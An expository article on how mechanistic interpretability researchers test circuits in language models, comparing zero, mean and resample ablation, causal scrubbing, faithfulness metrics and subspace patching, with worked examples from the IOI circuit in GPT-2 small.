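# Zero ablation, resampling and pruned circuits: do the circuits found in neural networks show how the model computes?

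## Circuits, ablation and what a circuit test measures

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers believe is responsible for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The search for circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning research that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network runs. These algorithms are encoded in millions or billions of learned numbers, not written by a programmer, so a claim to have found one needs a test. The usual test is ablation, in which researchers run the network, overwrite the outputs of the parts they want to remove, and see how the answer changes. If they overwrite everything outside a proposed circuit and the answer stays the same, they count that as evidence for the circuit.

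Researchers disagree over whether a circuit that passes an ablation test shows how the intact network computes, or only one way of getting the same answer out of its parts. Whether a circuit passes can depend on whether the removed outputs are replaced with zeros, averages or values from other inputs. Many circuits also come from an optimiser that deletes parts of the network as long as the answer stays the same, so the same procedure both produces the circuit and tests it.

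### The network as a graph

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer in a transformer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and they describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another by adding to it and reading from it. Each layer makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP. If r(i) is the stream after layer i, and a(i) and m(i) are the two additions, then

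r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i).

After the last layer, the network converts the stream into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the network assigns to that token coming next.

Attention heads move information between token positions. For the current position, a head computes a weight for each earlier position, takes a linear function of the vectors at those positions, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current position. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with high weight. The weights depend on a query vector from the current position and key vectors from the others, and the information moved depends on value vectors. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works within a single position, passing the vector there through a wide row of neurons and adding the result back. The heads in a layer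 run in parallel and add their outputs independently, so researchers can treat each head as a separate component. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model still used in much circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

Because the stream is a sum, each component's input is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. We can therefore treat the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each node to every later node that receives its output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in this graph for GPT-2 small. A circuit is a chosen set of these nodes or edges, and its complement is everything else. Overwriting a node changes what every later component receives from it, while overwriting an edge changes one term in the input to a single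 later component, and the other later components still receive the node's original output.

Researchers choose how finely to divide the graph. Some treat a whole attention head as one node, while others count the same head at two token positions as two nodes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat single MLP neurons as nodes.

### What goes in place of an activation

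An activation is the output of a component on a particular input. M(x) is the network's output on input x, A(x) is the activation of component A on that input, and M(x; A ← v) is the network's output when a researcher overwrites A's activation with v and recomputes everything downstream. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the common ablation methods in nearly this form.

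| Method | Output after ablation | What goes in |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | M(x; A ← 0) | zeros |
| Mean ablation | M(x; A ← E[A(X′)]) | the average activation over a stated set of inputs X′ |
| Resample ablation | M(x; A ← A(X′)) | the activation on one other input X′, drawn at random from a stated distribution |
| Counterfactual patching | M(x; A ← A(c(x))) | the activation on c(x), a prompt that matches x except in one chosen respect |

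To ablate a whole complement, the researcher does the same to every node or edge in it during a single run.

The methods remove different amounts of information. Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including what it contributes equally on every input. Mean ablation and resampling remove only what varies across the set of inputs and keep what is constant. If every prompt in the set ends where a name should follow, mean ablation keeps a head's signal that a name comes next but removes its signal about which name. The choice of input set therefore matters as much as the choice between averaging and sampling.

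Counterfactual patching preserves even more, because the matched prompt shares most of its tokens with the original. Researchers usually call the original prompt "clean" and the matched one "corrupt". Li and Janson class this method as only a partial ablation because the replacement still depends on the original input x and may leak information that helps with the task. The replacement is independent of x under zero, mean and resample ablation.

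All of these methods can put the network in a state that it never reaches on ordinary inputs. The network's response to such off-distribution activations may reveal little about how it normally works. Often a component never outputs zero, and it may never output its average either. A resampled activation is always one that the component outputs on some input, though it may be unusual in combination with activations from the original prompt. *Causal scrubbing*, a testing method from the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses resampling partly to reduce this problem. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss.

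Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt the output. It can delete information about x that later components needed. It can also "spoof" those components by inserting misleading information, so that the network treats x as some other input or as something unlike any input in its training data. A researcher who wants to know how much a component matters wants to measure only the first effect, but the measured damage includes both.

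### A component that outputs 4 or 6

A small example shows how much the methods' results can differ. Suppose component A outputs a = 4 on half of all inputs and a = 6 on the other half, and the rest of the network turns a into the output y. We can measure the damage from ablating A by the mean squared error between the new output and the original one.

The first case is y = a. Zero ablation outputs 0 when the true value is 4 or 6, so the squared error is 16 or 36, with an average of 26. Mean ablation substitutes 5, which is always off by 1, so the squared error is 1. Resampling substitutes 4 or 6 at random. Half the time this matches the original, and half the time it is off by 2, for a squared error of 4, so the average is 2.

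The output depends on A here, so removing A should increase the error. Any replacement chosen without knowing x gives an error of at least 1, the variance of a. Resampling doubles this because the replacement also varies randomly. Zero ablation adds 25 to the minimum, which is the square of A's average output and is unrelated to the information A carries. If A output 104 or 106 and the next layer subtracted 100, the network would compute the same function as before, but the error under zero ablation would rise from 26 to 11,026.

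Now let y = (a − 5)². Both 4 and 6 give 1, so the true output is always 1.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = a | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| y = (a − 5)² | 576 | 1 | 0 |

Zero ablation changes the output from 1 to 25, a squared error of 576. Mean ablation sets A to 5, a value it never takes, and the network outputs 0, which it never does on a real input. The resulting error of 1 wrongly suggests that the output depends on which value A took. Resampling does not change the output, so it gives the correct error of 0.

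None of the three is the safe choice in both cases. Mean ablation does best when the rest of the network uses a linearly, and it misleads when the rest of the network is nonlinear around the average. Resampling does best in the nonlinear case and misleads in the linear one. A constant tuned to the task would be 5 in the first case and either 4 or 6 in the second, with errors of 1 and 0, though whether such tuning is fair is a separate question. The error of 0 under resampling means that the variation in A is irrelevant to y. The network still needs A, because the output is a constant 1 only if A always lands at a distance of 1 from 5. Someone who wanted to know where the 1 comes from would have to keep A in the circuit.

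### The indirect object identification circuit

Real components output vectors with hundreds of entries, which have too many possible values to list. Later papers return most often to the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in GPT-2 small and described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". To get this answer, it is enough to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

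Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. At each step they used path patching, replacing the signal along one route through the network with the signal from a prompt with different names, and measured how much worse the model's answer became. They identified 26 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes. In the prompt above, the classes do the following.

| Class | Heads | Role |
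|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | carry information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | at the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | produce the same signal by another route, from what the Previous Token heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | at the last token, pick up the signal and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
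| Name Mover | 3 | at the last token, attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | do as the Name Movers do, but lower the logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | take over the copying when the Name Movers are out of action |

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation. They had considered zero ablation but rejected it because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant; it also gave noisy results in practice. They took the averages over a second set of prompts, called ABC, which have the same sentence templates but three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". They used these prompts, in which no name repeats, because every IOI prompt repeats a name and averaging over IOI prompts would have preserved the information that a name was repeated.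 They also averaged within each template, so that a given position always held the same part of speech.

The measure of success was the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averages 3.56 for the intact model and 3.10 when every head outside the circuit is overwritten, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

That figure holds for a particular set-up. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running in full, so they ablated only attention heads outside the circuit. They found that knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task at all. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-ran the test with small changes in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Resampling from the ABC prompts instead of averaging over them gave lower scores. Overwriting edges instead of the nodes overwritten in the original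 test gave higher scores, and at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median went well above 100%.

### Removing the part and removing the rest

The 87% comes from ablating everything outside the circuit. It bears on whether the circuit suffices for the behaviour when the rest of the network contributes nothing specific to the prompt. Ablating a component and leaving everything else in place tests whether the network can still produce the behaviour without that component. These two tests can give very different results, though people sometimes describe both as showing that a part "matters".

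The Name Movers are the clearest case in which removal alone would hide a component's importance. Path patching shows that these three heads have the largest direct positive effect on the answer in the intact model. Yet when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads changed their behaviour and took over the copying. This is how they discovered the Backup Name Movers. They guessed that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but did not test this.

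A researcher can also run the test in the opposite direction, by feeding the model the corrupt prompt, restoring clean activations inside the circuit and checking whether the right answer comes back. Miller and colleagues point out that this is a looser test of sufficiency than ablating the complement on a clean prompt. The restored activations can also reach the output along edges outside the circuit, whereas overwriting every edge in the complement confines the clean signal to the circuit's edges.

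### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A faithfulness score is a number for how well the model's output survives when the complement is ablated. Let F(C) be the average logit difference, or some other measure of task performance, when only circuit C keeps its own activations; F(M) the value for the intact model; and F(∅) the value when every node in the graph is ablated. The normalised form, which Arora and colleagues use, is

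faithfulness = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)].

A score of 1 means that the circuit and the model perform equally well on average, and a score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than an empty one. Wang and colleagues' 87% is a simpler ratio, F(C)/F(M), without the empty-circuit baseline.

The normalised score can exceed 1. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 1.486 under mean ablation for IOI circuits found by a pruning algorithm, which means that those circuits favoured the correct name by a wider margin than the model does. The circuits do the task well, but as a description of the model they are off by almost 50%.

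The other common form compares whole probability distributions. If the intact model gives the next token t the probability p(t), and the circuit gives it q(t), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) · log[p(t) / q(t)],

with the sum running over all tokens. Conmy and colleagues average it over prompts, with every edge outside the circuit overwritten by its activation on a corrupt prompt. It is 0 when the two distributions agree and grows without limit as they part, so lower is better. It is also stricter than an average logit difference in two respects. The logit difference involves only two tokens, so a circuit could rank "Mary" above "John" and still give most of the probability to some third word. And an average of differences allows an overshoot on one prompt to cancel a shortfall on another, which cannot happen with KL divergence because it is never negative. The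 cancelling is a practical worry. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matches the model on average and misses by a wide margin on many single prompts.

Either kind of score can be high for a circuit that leaves out half of what the model does. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical circuits side by side and gives the right answer if either of them fires. One of the two alone is perfectly faithful. To catch such cases they add a second criterion, completeness: the circuit should contain everything that the model uses for the behaviour, so circuit and model should stay alike when both lose the same parts. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

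|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where the backslash means "with K also ablated". In the two-circuit model, take K to be the whole of the circuit that the researcher found. Nothing is left on one side, and on the other the twin still does the job, so the score is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave low incompleteness scores. However, they reported that the circuit failed its hardest test, a greedy search for subsets with high scores, which found some with a score of 3.09, or 87% of the model's entire logit difference.

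Later papers often check completeness by removing a single subset, the full circuit. Arora and colleagues define completeness as F(complement) − F(∅), divided by F(M) − F(∅). It measures what the model can still do without the circuit, so a good value is 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the same idea, called necessity, and measures it with task accuracy. This check takes much less compute than a search over subsets, but it is weaker, because the circuit and the model can differ when parts are removed one by one and still match when all of them are removed together.

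The third criterion, minimality, asks that the circuit contain nothing superfluous. For each node v in the circuit there should be some set K of other circuit nodes such that

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large; in words, v makes a difference once K is out of the way. The set K is there because of redundancy, since a backup head makes no difference until the heads it backs up are gone. Every head in the IOI circuit passes, some of them barely, with an effect of around 1% of the original logit difference. In much of the later literature minimality is simply the share of the network's edges that the circuit keeps.

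### The score and the mechanism

These numbers don't establish whether the circuit computes the behaviour in the way the intact model does. That property is mechanistic faithfulness, though "faithful" is often used for both the property and the score. Wang and colleagues' own comparison shows that the two can differ. They built a naive version of their circuit without the Backup or Negative Name Movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46, even though the naive circuit omits two heads that push against the correct answer in the model's normal operation. The naive circuit therefore has the better score, but knocking out random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete.

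The test itself can also give misleading scores, because the components inside the circuit run on inputs that now contain replacement values. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion. A circuit that performs the computation in the intact model may score badly because its components don't work properly on the altered inputs, and another circuit may score well only because its components happen to tolerate them.

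A circuit that captures how GPT-2 small chooses a name should choose the wrong name when the model does. Zhang and colleagues tested this by re-scoring the 26-head IOI circuit, which had a normalised faithfulness of 0.956 under mean ablation. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answers correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. This disagreement barely affects the average score because the model errs on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts. Resampling lowered the score to 0.644 and agreement on correct answers to 91.2%, but raised agreement on errors to 40.6%.

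Fragility could explain part of this gap, since errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can flip. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, and for IOI the gap remained in every configuration. They then restored some of the heads that the circuit leaves out, at 63 combinations of head and token position. On a separate test set, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. The omitted heads evidently influence the full model's choice of name. The circuit may still be a sound account of how the model gets IOI right, which is what Wang and colleagues wanted to explain, but it doesn't account well for how the model chooses between the two names when it gets the answer wrong.

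## The case for resampling over zero and mean ablation

The IOI circuit scored much lower under resampling than under mean ablation in Zhang and colleagues' test, so anyone judging the circuit needs a reason to prefer one score to the other. A team at Redwood Research argued for resampling in *Causal scrubbing* in December 2022.

The team argues that when researchers say a component doesn't matter for a behaviour, the claim worth testing is that the network doesn't depend on which of the component's values goes with which input. The network may still depend on the general spread of those values. It can't ignore them altogether, because overwriting them with enormous numbers destroys the model's behaviour in practice. Substituting an activation from a randomly chosen input tests the claim directly, because that activation has the usual properties of the component's output but no connection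 to the right answer for the current prompt. Zero and mean ablation instead test whether a slightly different network, one without the component, still performs well. The team gives three ways in which these tests can mislead.

### Three objections to zeros and averages

Zero and mean ablation take the model off-distribution in a way that *Causal scrubbing* calls unprincipled. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, and its outputs on real inputs form a ring when plotted. The average lies in the empty middle of the ring, and zero may also be far from the ring. Later layers never received such values in training, so their response is arbitrary, and the ablated model may do better or worse than it should. *Causal scrubbing* notes that zero ablation is slightly more reasonable for a model trained with dropout, because dropout sets some activations to zero during training.

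The objection to zero and mean ablation assumes that later layers respond badly to unfamiliar values. It is weak when those layers use the activation linearly, or when the component often outputs something close to zero or to its average. Even a resampled activation, which is familiar on its own, can be unfamiliar in combination with the others.

Unfamiliar values can also change a performance score for reasons unrelated to the component's importance. The team gives the example of a regression model, which predicts a number, with a module that is irrelevant on the data under study. Setting the module to its average output happens to raise the model's predictions. Suppose the true answer is 10, the model predicts 12, and mean ablation adds 1. The error grows from 2 to 3, so the module looks useful. On data where the model predicts 8, the same ablation cuts the error from 2 to 1, so the module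 looks harmful. Resampling avoids both mistakes because none of the values the module outputs on these data affects the prediction.

That last step holds only if the replacement values come from the data under study. An activation from another kind of input could shift the answer just as the average did. Scoring the model against the right answers also causes part of the problem. Measuring how far the ablation moved the model's own output would give a shift of 1 in both cases. This would still wrongly suggest that the module matters, but it could no longer make an ablation look like an improvement.

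Finally, the team objects that zeros and averages remove variation that the model may depend on. Suppose a model has three modules, M1, M2 and M3, and was trained with dropout. It normally relies on M1 and M2, but when dropout switches off M2, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's average output is zero, zero and mean ablation both have the same effect as dropout. M3 takes over and the score barely changes, so M2 appears irrelevant even though the model uses it on every ordinary run. Resampling M2 gives the model a plausible but wrong signal, and performance falls.

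The team calls this example "somewhat unrealistic". It requires a backup that switches on when a component's output is set to zero, but not when it is replaced with an ordinary but wrong value. GPT-2 small contains something similar, since the Backup Name Movers took over when Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Movers. But backups can also hide a component's importance under resampling. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues in which this happened under activation patching, where the replacement comes from another input. Which method is better in the example also depends on the question. If the question is whether the model can manage without M2, zero ablation gives the right answer, and the damage under resampling is partly what Li and Janson call spoofing.

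### How causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis

Resampling a single component tests only whether that component matters. Causal scrubbing uses resampling to test a full explanation, including claims about what each component computes. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the model, a smaller graph of the algorithm that the researcher thinks the model runs, and a map from each node of the algorithm to a node of the model.

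*Causal scrubbing* illustrates this with a small network that takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B checks whether the second is, and node D checks whether at least one of them is. D also receives the output of a node C, but under the hypothesis neither C nor the third number matters.

If this is true, two kinds of swap should be harmless. The first exchanges activations that are equivalent under the hypothesis. For example, the first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on either input should work equally well. The second replaces anything irrelevant with its value on any input. C's activation can come from any input, and so can the second and third numbers when they feed into A.

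The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis permits. One run might go like this:

1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). At least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3, so D should come out true.
2. Draw another input on which D should come out true, such as (8, 0, 4), and use it as the reference for everything that feeds into D.
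3. For A, draw an input that matches (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 2, 1). For B, draw one that matches it on whether the second number is, such as (1, 3, 6).
4. Compute A with 9 as its first number and the other two from a random input. Compute B in the same way, with 3 as its second number.
5. Take C's activation from one more random input, and run D on all three activations.
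6. Score the output against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

The researcher repeats this many times and averages the loss, which should equal the intact model's loss if the hypothesis is right. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft by the same team, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the method equivalently in terms of entropy. The values entering each step of the proposed algorithm keep the joint distribution they have on ordinary inputs, and everything else is as random as possible.

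This tests only whether inputs that agree on the check are interchangeable at A, not whether A's activation stores the result of its check in any readable form. So if two features always occur together in the dataset, the test cannot show that someone has mistaken a detector of one for a detector of the other.

The team reports results as a percentage of loss recovered:

% recovered = 100 × (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

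L_model is the intact model's loss, and L_scrubbed is its loss after all the swaps. L_shuffled is the loss when the researcher shuffles the correct answers among the model's outputs. Shuffling gives a higher loss than a cautious guess with no information, so 0% is a low baseline. The percentage can be negative or exceed 100%, and the team warns against reading it as a fraction of the behaviour explained.

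They tested the method on a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A hypothesis about which three heads carry the result to the output, and what each one checks, recovered 93%. Adding an account of how two of those heads get their information lowered this to 88%. Adding an account for only the third head lowered it to 84%, and adding both lowered it to 72%. Testing the fullest version mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, so each added claim gives the hypothesis another way to fail the test.

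The team then studied induction heads in a two-layer language model. These heads continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text has reached "A" again, they predict "B". The simple account of these heads recovered only 35%. A revised account, which let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and let information flow along several more routes, recovered 86%.

It is hard to say whether 72% or 86% is good. Some months later, one of the researchers commented under the post: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Buck Shlegeris, another of the researchers, wrote in a later review of *Causal scrubbing* that he still considered the method the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation explains. But he said it had mainly produced negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon the field within months. He thought few others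 had adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad, and he believed they deserved to look bad.

One commenter worried that the method is too strict. A reply under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (March 2023) disagrees, arguing that anyone who claims a model has a certain structure must also accept that every swap is harmless, so a failed test counts against the claim. That is right if the claim is meant literally, but most interpretations are approximations. The team admits that it is inconsistent here, because it permits only swaps between exactly equivalent inputs but accepts hypotheses with imperfect scores.

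### Drawing irrelevant activations together or separately

A hypothesis usually implies that many activations are irrelevant, and the researcher must decide whether to take them all from one random input or from several. Suppose R, S, X and Y are irrelevant, with R and S feeding into one important node and X and Y into another. We could take all four from the same input, take R and S from one input and X and Y from another, or use a separate input for each. *Causal scrubbing* treats these as tests of slightly different hypotheses. Using separate inputs allows more swaps, so it tests a more specific claim.

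By default, the algorithm takes all the irrelevant activations that feed into a node from one random input, and uses a new input for the next node. The team gives two reasons for not drawing each activation separately. First, the result would depend on how the researcher drew the graph. Heads in the same layer would share an input if the layer were one node, but would have different inputs if each head were its own node, even though the network is the same. Second, the team thinks a node's inputs should be "somewhat reasonable", with some of the correlations they have in training, though it isn't sure which correlations matter.

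Resampling activations from separate inputs can create a combination that is off-distribution even when each activation is on-distribution, so the objection to zero and mean ablation can apply to resampling too. Suppose two components P and Q each output 1 or −1 equally often and always match, and the next layer computes P − Q. The result is 0 on every real input, and it stays 0 if both activations come from the same random input. If they come from separate inputs, the result is 2 or −2 half the time, which never happens on real inputs.

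The default preserves correlations among irrelevant activations that feed into the same node, but not between irrelevant and important activations, which come from different inputs by design.

Breaking correlations can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model's answer contains random interference e, which a researcher writes as e/2 + e/2. If each half comes from a different input, the halves partly cancel, and their sum has half the variance of e. The scrubbed model then has less noise than the real one. The team acknowledges this effect. It weakens their complaint that zero and mean ablation affect performance unpredictably, because resampling can do so too.

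### False hypotheses that pass

*Causal scrubbing* does not claim that its method would reject every false hypothesis, and its appendix includes a game in which a false one does very well. A model receives a number and must guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model cannot compute. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0 in both modes. The model guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode, for an average of 0.25 points when both modes are equally common.

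Suppose someone claims that the model outputs its guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode. Under this claim, a hard case whose answer is 1 is equivalent to an easy case in which the model guesses 1. Half of the swaps for hard cases therefore replace "I don't know" with the right answer, which the model never had, and the average score on hard cases rises from 0 to 5. The average on easy cases falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but the overall average is still about 2.6.

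*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* looks for such failures in small artificial graphs whose true workings are known. The method did well in the first test, on a graph that added four digits in a fixed order. The researchers tried all 24 hypotheses about the order. Correct hypotheses had a loss of about 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers, and the loss grew with the number of additions a hypothesis got wrong.

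But the method also passed a plainly false hypothesis. In this example, the graph should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, but it mistakenly adds 2 to the total, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis treats the last number as irrelevant, so the method resamples it. Half the time, this changes nothing. A quarter of the time it replaces 1 with −1, which cancels the mistake and gives an error of 0, and a quarter of the time it replaces −1 with 1, which gives an error of 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

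This kind of cancellation can only happen if the model makes mistakes, since a perfect model's loss can only get worse. The losses on individual inputs would have shown it, and the Redwood team told the researchers it had begun to check them. One commenter suggested comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original's instead of comparing their average losses. Another objected that this would penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise. The first replied that what looks like noise on one dataset may determine how the model behaves on another, which is a good reason to explain it if the aim is to predict behaviour on new data.

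Even a perfect match in outputs doesn't show that an explanation includes everything the model computes. A reply under the *Causal scrubbing* appendix gives the example of a model that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). An explanation with a single sin(x) gives the same output on every input but omits two of the three terms. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' naive IOI circuit came close to the model's score but left out the Negative Name Movers.

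*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also points out that the method can't separate hypotheses that are extensionally equivalent (they give the same output for every input). For example, if a hypothesis has a single node for "sorts the list", a model will pass whether it uses quicksort or mergesort. A commenter replied that the fault is in the hypothesis, not the method, because a model that ran mergesort would fail if the hypothesis matched each step of quicksort to a part of the model. The researchers agreed, and said they had meant to warn that people easily forget what a coarse hypothesis leaves unspecified. The equivalence also holds only on the test data, so two procedures that both pass could behave differently on other inputs.

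A related problem is that researchers may redraw the model's graph in any form that computes the same function on the dataset, for example to split one component into several terms. Under the same rule, they could replace the entire model with a lookup table, and testing the table would reveal nothing about the network. Chan and colleagues call this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

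### When only part of an activation comes from another input

Researchers often suspect that a feature occupies a single direction within a component's output, so they replace the activation only along that direction. Let v be a vector of length 1, and let p(A) and p(B) be the projections of the component's activations on prompts A and B onto v. Patching from A into B gives

patched activation = act(B) + (p(A) − p(B)) · v.

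Causal scrubbing also lets a researcher rewrite an activation as its projection onto a direction plus a remainder, and claim that only the projection matters. Makelov and colleagues show that patching that direction can produce the expected change in behaviour even if the model does not normally use it.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. All of the signal passes through the third. We can then patch from input 3 into input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units.

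| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 1, patched from 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The output changes to 3, as it would if the patch had overwritten the stored input, but the unit that carries the signal hasn't changed. The patch took the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and transferred it to the dormant one. Both original activations came from real inputs, but the network never produces the patched activation.

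They found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They searched for this direction in an MLP layer between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared.

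| What they patched | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model, while replacing one direction within it removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that activation are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the MLP's output. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues count it as a success. They therefore want evidence beyond a patch's effect on the output, rather than rejecting subspace patching.

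Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had conceded that the labels in the three-unit network are artificial, because rotating the hidden units can make the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal. Their check also does not detect the illusion in that network, since the direction still changes the output from 1 to 3 after the part that cannot affect the output is removed.

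The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss, since the same check cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. The MLP may still contain two real signals that normally cancel, with the patch disturbing only one. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their results suggest that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair. Distributed alignment search is still used, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes it. Researchers who find a direction this way can at least compare the effect of patching it with the effect of patching the whole component. In GPT-2 small, that comparison was enough to reveal a possible problem.

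## The case for replacing activations with a constant

The Redwood team's objections apply to any replacement value that a component never outputs, which includes most constants. Many researchers still use constants, but they disagree about which is best, largely because they use ablation for different purposes.

### Zeros and circuits that work alone

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue that a circuit for a task should be able to do the task by itself, and that researchers should test this by deleting everything else, which amounts to setting it to zero. Some papers call such a standalone circuit a sheaf. Yu and colleagues think other replacements make the test too easy, because the new values "often still retain vestiges of information about the original input". They reject the objection that zeros take the model too far from its normal activations.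 Wang and colleagues had decided against zeros partly because the results were noisy, but Yu and colleagues suspect that weaknesses in the circuit, rather than the test, caused the noise.

They measure success by the circuit's accuracy on the task, which they call functional faithfulness. A circuit can be functionally faithful without being mechanistically faithful, since it may reach the right answers in a different way from the intact model. They object to KL divergence over the whole vocabulary because it penalises a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task.

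Yu and colleagues compared circuits that two search algorithms found in GPT-2 small. ACDC, by Conmy and colleagues, removes edges one at a time, replacing each with an activation from a corrupt prompt. DiscoGP, Yu and colleagues' own algorithm, learns which edges to keep while setting the others to zero. Both kept roughly 2.5 to 3% of the edges. The table gives each circuit's accuracy with everything outside it set to zero.

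| Task | Example | ACDC | DiscoGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "… John gave a drink to" → "Mary" | 51.6% | 100% |
| Agreement | "Many girls insulted" → "themselves" | 85.2% | 95.5% |
| Factual recall | "The capital city of Canada is" → "Ottawa" | 0.1% | 96.6% |

Guessing between the two names would give 50% on IOI, so the ACDC circuit can't do that task alone. But the comparison favours DiscoGP, which optimised its circuits under the same zeros that the test used. ACDC chose its edges for a setting where other activations, not zeros, replace the removed ones. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) includes DiscoGP among its baselines but warns that the use of zeros makes it less directly comparable with the others.

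The 51.6% also doesn't show that ACDC picked the wrong edges. When Yu and colleagues instead kept only the part of the model outside the ACDC circuit, accuracy on IOI was 50.6%. Neither part can choose the right name without the other. Perhaps the computation is split between them, or perhaps zeroing one part breaks the other.

To show that other replacements leak information, Yu and colleagues compared the original activation on each edge with its replacement using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For IOI, the similarity averaged 0.943 under mean ablation and 0.996 when the replacement came from a prompt with the key tokens altered. They conclude that edges "knocked out" in these ways may still carry a lot of information about the task.

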